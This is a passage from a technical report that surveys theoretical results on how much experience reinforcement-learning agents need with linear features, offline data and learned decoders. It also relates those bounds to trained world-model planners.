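The same features would be fine for supervised learning, where only the average error on a fixed distribution of examples matters. But an agent has to pick the best of a huge number of options, so it needs an accurate estimate for one particular option. Planners that exploit errors in a learned model have the same problem.

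*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that an agent needs far fewer tests if a larger loss is acceptable. The simplest case is a single decision among any number of actions, whose rewards are linear in $d$ features up to an error $\varepsilon$. The agent tests about $4d \log\log d + 16$ actions, chosen so that their feature vectors cover the space well, and fits a linear function to the results. The action with the highest fitted reward then has a true reward within $2\varepsilon(1 + \sqrt{2d})$ of the best. With 192 features, about 1,300 tests are enough, but the bound on the loss is about $41\varepsilon$. Keeping the loss close to $\varepsilon$ again requires exponentially many tests for some sets of features.

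The method extends to long problems in which the agent can restart a simulator from any state. The loss is then of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/(1-\gamma)^2$, so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ by 10,000.

### Exact fits

When features fit values exactly, how much experience they save depends on which policies' values they fit. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, prove that if the values of all policies are linear in the features, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of features, even without a simulator. A small enough error in the fit does little harm. Their method learns to skip states where the choice of action hardly matters, which leaves a problem with linear transitions and rewards that existing methods can solve. The method is not computationally efficient, and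 they leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

If a representation is only guaranteed to fit the optimal policy's values, planning can take a number of queries exponential in the horizon or the number of features, even with a simulator that the agent can query at any state. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári prove this in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020). In their construction, every state offers the same very large set of actions, and one secret action is always best. Taking it gives a reward and ends the episode, while any other new action leads one level down. The reward for the secret action shrinks at every level, from large at the top to almost undetectable among random rewards at the bottom.

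For $d = 10{,}000$ and $H = 100$, their formulas give about $10^{34}$ actions. The random rewards at the bottom occur with probability below $10^{-18}$, and a planner needs at least about $10^{17}$ queries.

Most robots don't have $10^{34}$ distinct actions, so the size of the action set matters. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, show that the number of simulator queries needed can still be exponential when the number of actions is of order $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$, which is 10 in this example, constants aside. But the exponent is then also of order 10, not 100. For a fixed number of actions $A$, they prove an upper bound that is polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$, where $\delta$ is the permitted loss. This bound holds for several classes of problem, including exactly linear optimal action values with deterministic transitions.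 With 192 features, 100 steps, 4 actions and a permitted loss of 0.1, $(dH/\delta)^A$ is about $10^{21}$, so the polynomial bound doesn't guarantee a feasible number of queries.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a large gap between the best action and the second best helps only an agent with a simulator. With such a gap, rough estimates are enough to identify the best action. In the paper's example, however, each step ends the episode with a probability of at least one half, and the agent learns something useful only by guessing the best action or surviving to the last step. A simulator lets the agent start at the last step.

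The table also includes a 2013 result by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy, which showed that exact linear values are enough for efficient learning when nothing is random. "Exponential" describes the worst problem in each class.

| What the features fit | With a simulator | Without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The best action, with a clear margin | exponential | exponential |
| Every policy's values, with error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ | exponential | exponential |
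| Every policy's values, with a much smaller error | polynomial | polynomial |
| Optimal values, exactly | exponential | exponential |
| The same, with a large gap between actions | polynomial | exponential |
| The same, with no randomness | polynomial | polynomial |

### Data that cover the right states

An agent that learns from an archive doesn't choose its own experience, so how well it can learn depends on what the archive contains. Chen and Jiang measure the archive's coverage with a coefficient $C$. For each state-action pair, they divide the probability that a policy visits the pair at a given time step by the pair's frequency in the data, and $C$ is the largest such ratio across all pairs, policies and time steps. If the functions the agent can represent also satisfy the completeness condition described earlier, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to $C$ and to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$.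 That number grows exponentially with the horizon only if $C$ does.

In the tree with $H$ levels, at least one ending makes up no more than $1/2^{H-1}$ of any dataset, and some policy reaches that ending every time. $C$ is therefore at least $2^{H-1}$, which is $2^{99}$ for 100 levels. The two-room floor plan has 804 pairs of cell and action, so an archive that covers them evenly has a $C$ of at most 804, however long the episodes are.

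Demonstrations can help even more. Du and colleagues point out that if the best policy is linear in the features, an agent that copies an expert needs only a polynomial number of examples, because the expert has already found the final state that gives the reward.

### Exploring without a decoder

So far the agent has been given its representation. Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, study what happens when it must learn one from images. They assume that each image comes from exactly one hidden state, so the correct decoder could recover the state from a single image. The agent has a list of candidate decoders that includes the correct one.

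The agent needs a decoder to explore, but it can only learn the decoder by exploring. In TwoRoom, an agent that has never gone through the door has no images of the second room to train on. To go there on purpose, it must recognize which places are new. If its decoder treats a flickering lamp as part of the state, every flicker looks like a new place. In the corridor with the key, a decoder that ignores the key gives the agent no reason to go back through the same cells after picking up the key.

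The main negative result of Amortila and colleagues uses $N$ trees with $N$ endings each. Every episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the agent gets a reward only if it reaches the ending whose number matches the tree's. The images show the tree's number shifted by an unknown constant, and each candidate decoder corresponds to one possible shift. The agent knows everything else about the problem. With about a million trees, an episode takes only 20 moves, and seeing one tree's true number would reveal the shift. Without that, the agent tests one shift per episode, so finding the right one takes about 500,000 episodes on average. The researchers prove that every method needs at least on the order of $N/\log N$ episodes.

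They then ask which classes of problem remain learnable from images instead of true states, if the experience needed can grow only with the logarithm of the number of decoders, as it does in supervised learning. Most of the classes studied in theory fail this test, including those that assume linear optimal values. An agent needs a good representation to use the structure of the values, and that structure is too weak for the agent to learn a representation from it. Problems where states with equal optimal action values can be merged ($Q^*$-irrelevance, as in the corridor example) also fail. The paper leaves open whether bisimulation passes.

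Classes that restrict the transitions do better. One such restriction requires a fixed distribution $\mu$ over states and a moderate number $C$ such that, for every transition,

$$P(s' \mid s, a) \le C\,\mu(s')$$

The number of samples is then polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions and $C$, and only logarithmic in the number of decoders. If there are finitely many states, $C$ never has to exceed their number, because $\mu$ can be uniform. For the two-room floor plan, $C$ need not be larger than 201, however many images the camera can produce. But if movement is deterministic and infinitely many states are reachable, for example when a block can lie at any angle, no finite $C$ works, so this theorem gives no guarantee.

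### Block MDPs

Theorists best understand the block MDP, a problem with a small number of hidden states, each with its own set of images. Exploring well requires a decoder that maps images to states, but training the decoder requires images from good exploration. Successful methods solve this by working forward through the episode. They first learn a set of policies that together reach every possible state at an early step. These policies collect images for training the decoder, which then helps find policies that reach the states one step later.

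MusIK, which Zakaria Mhammedi, Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin introduced in 2023, learns its decoder by multi-step inverse dynamics, the action-prediction objective described earlier. It is computationally efficient, and its sample requirement grows at the best possible rate as the permitted loss in return shrinks. This guarantee is much stronger than that of any latent planner in this report, but it depends on systematic exploration as well as the training loss, so adding an inverse dynamics loss to a model trained on a fixed dataset does not provide it.

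The million trees are consistent with these guarantees. They contain on the order of $N^2$ states in total, so a bound polynomial in the number of states allows $N$ episodes.

Amortila and colleagues also describe a way around the circle when the true states become available after each training episode, as they can in a simulator. The agent alternates between training a decoder on all the data so far and running an ordinary learning algorithm on the decoded states. They prove that this works with any algorithm that would succeed on the true states, and that the extra experience needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. This result supports using the simulator's measurements in training, as several methods in earlier sections do. A second version doesn't need the true states. It trains the decoder so that the next decoded state is predictable, but it requires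 stronger assumptions about what the agent's networks can represent.

### What the bounds say about trained networks

An exponential lower bound shows that every method needs exponentially much experience on some problem in a class, not that typical problems are this hard. Du and colleagues argue that their result is not an oddity, because almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. But the tree would be just as hard with any features chosen without knowing where the reward is, because the states along the way give no information about its position. In tasks such as pushing a block or crossing a room, by contrast, neighbouring states have related values, and an encoder can learn this from recorded episodes.

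The bounds are also of little use for current models. If the agent used LeWorldModel's 192 components as features, an error of 0.1 would make $e^{d\delta^2/16}$ about 1.1, and even an error of 0.5 would raise it only to about 20, so the theorem implies almost nothing about a state of this size. With 192 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee of Lattimore and colleagues allows a loss of about 140,000 times the fitting error, constants aside, although total discounted reward can be at most 100. Limiting the loss to 10 would require a fit accurate to about 0.00007 everywhere. Trained networks probably have errors between the ranges covered by the two results, so neither applies.

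It is also hard to check whether a trained network meets the premises, because they concern the largest error over all states, and often over all policies, while experiments usually report average errors on recorded data. Lattimore and colleagues note that the average and the largest error behave quite differently.

The bounds are more useful for showing which extra information removes the difficulty. A planner with a goal image is given the ending it must reach, so in the tree with known transitions it would need no further experience. Most of the planners in earlier sections have this advantage. They also learn from an archive that somebody else collected, so they avoid the circular dependence between exploration and decoding. They still have to learn the transitions, and how much experience that takes depends on whether the archive covers the states their plans pass through. H-JEPA's results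 on AntMaze, which depended heavily on the choice of recordings, fit this account.
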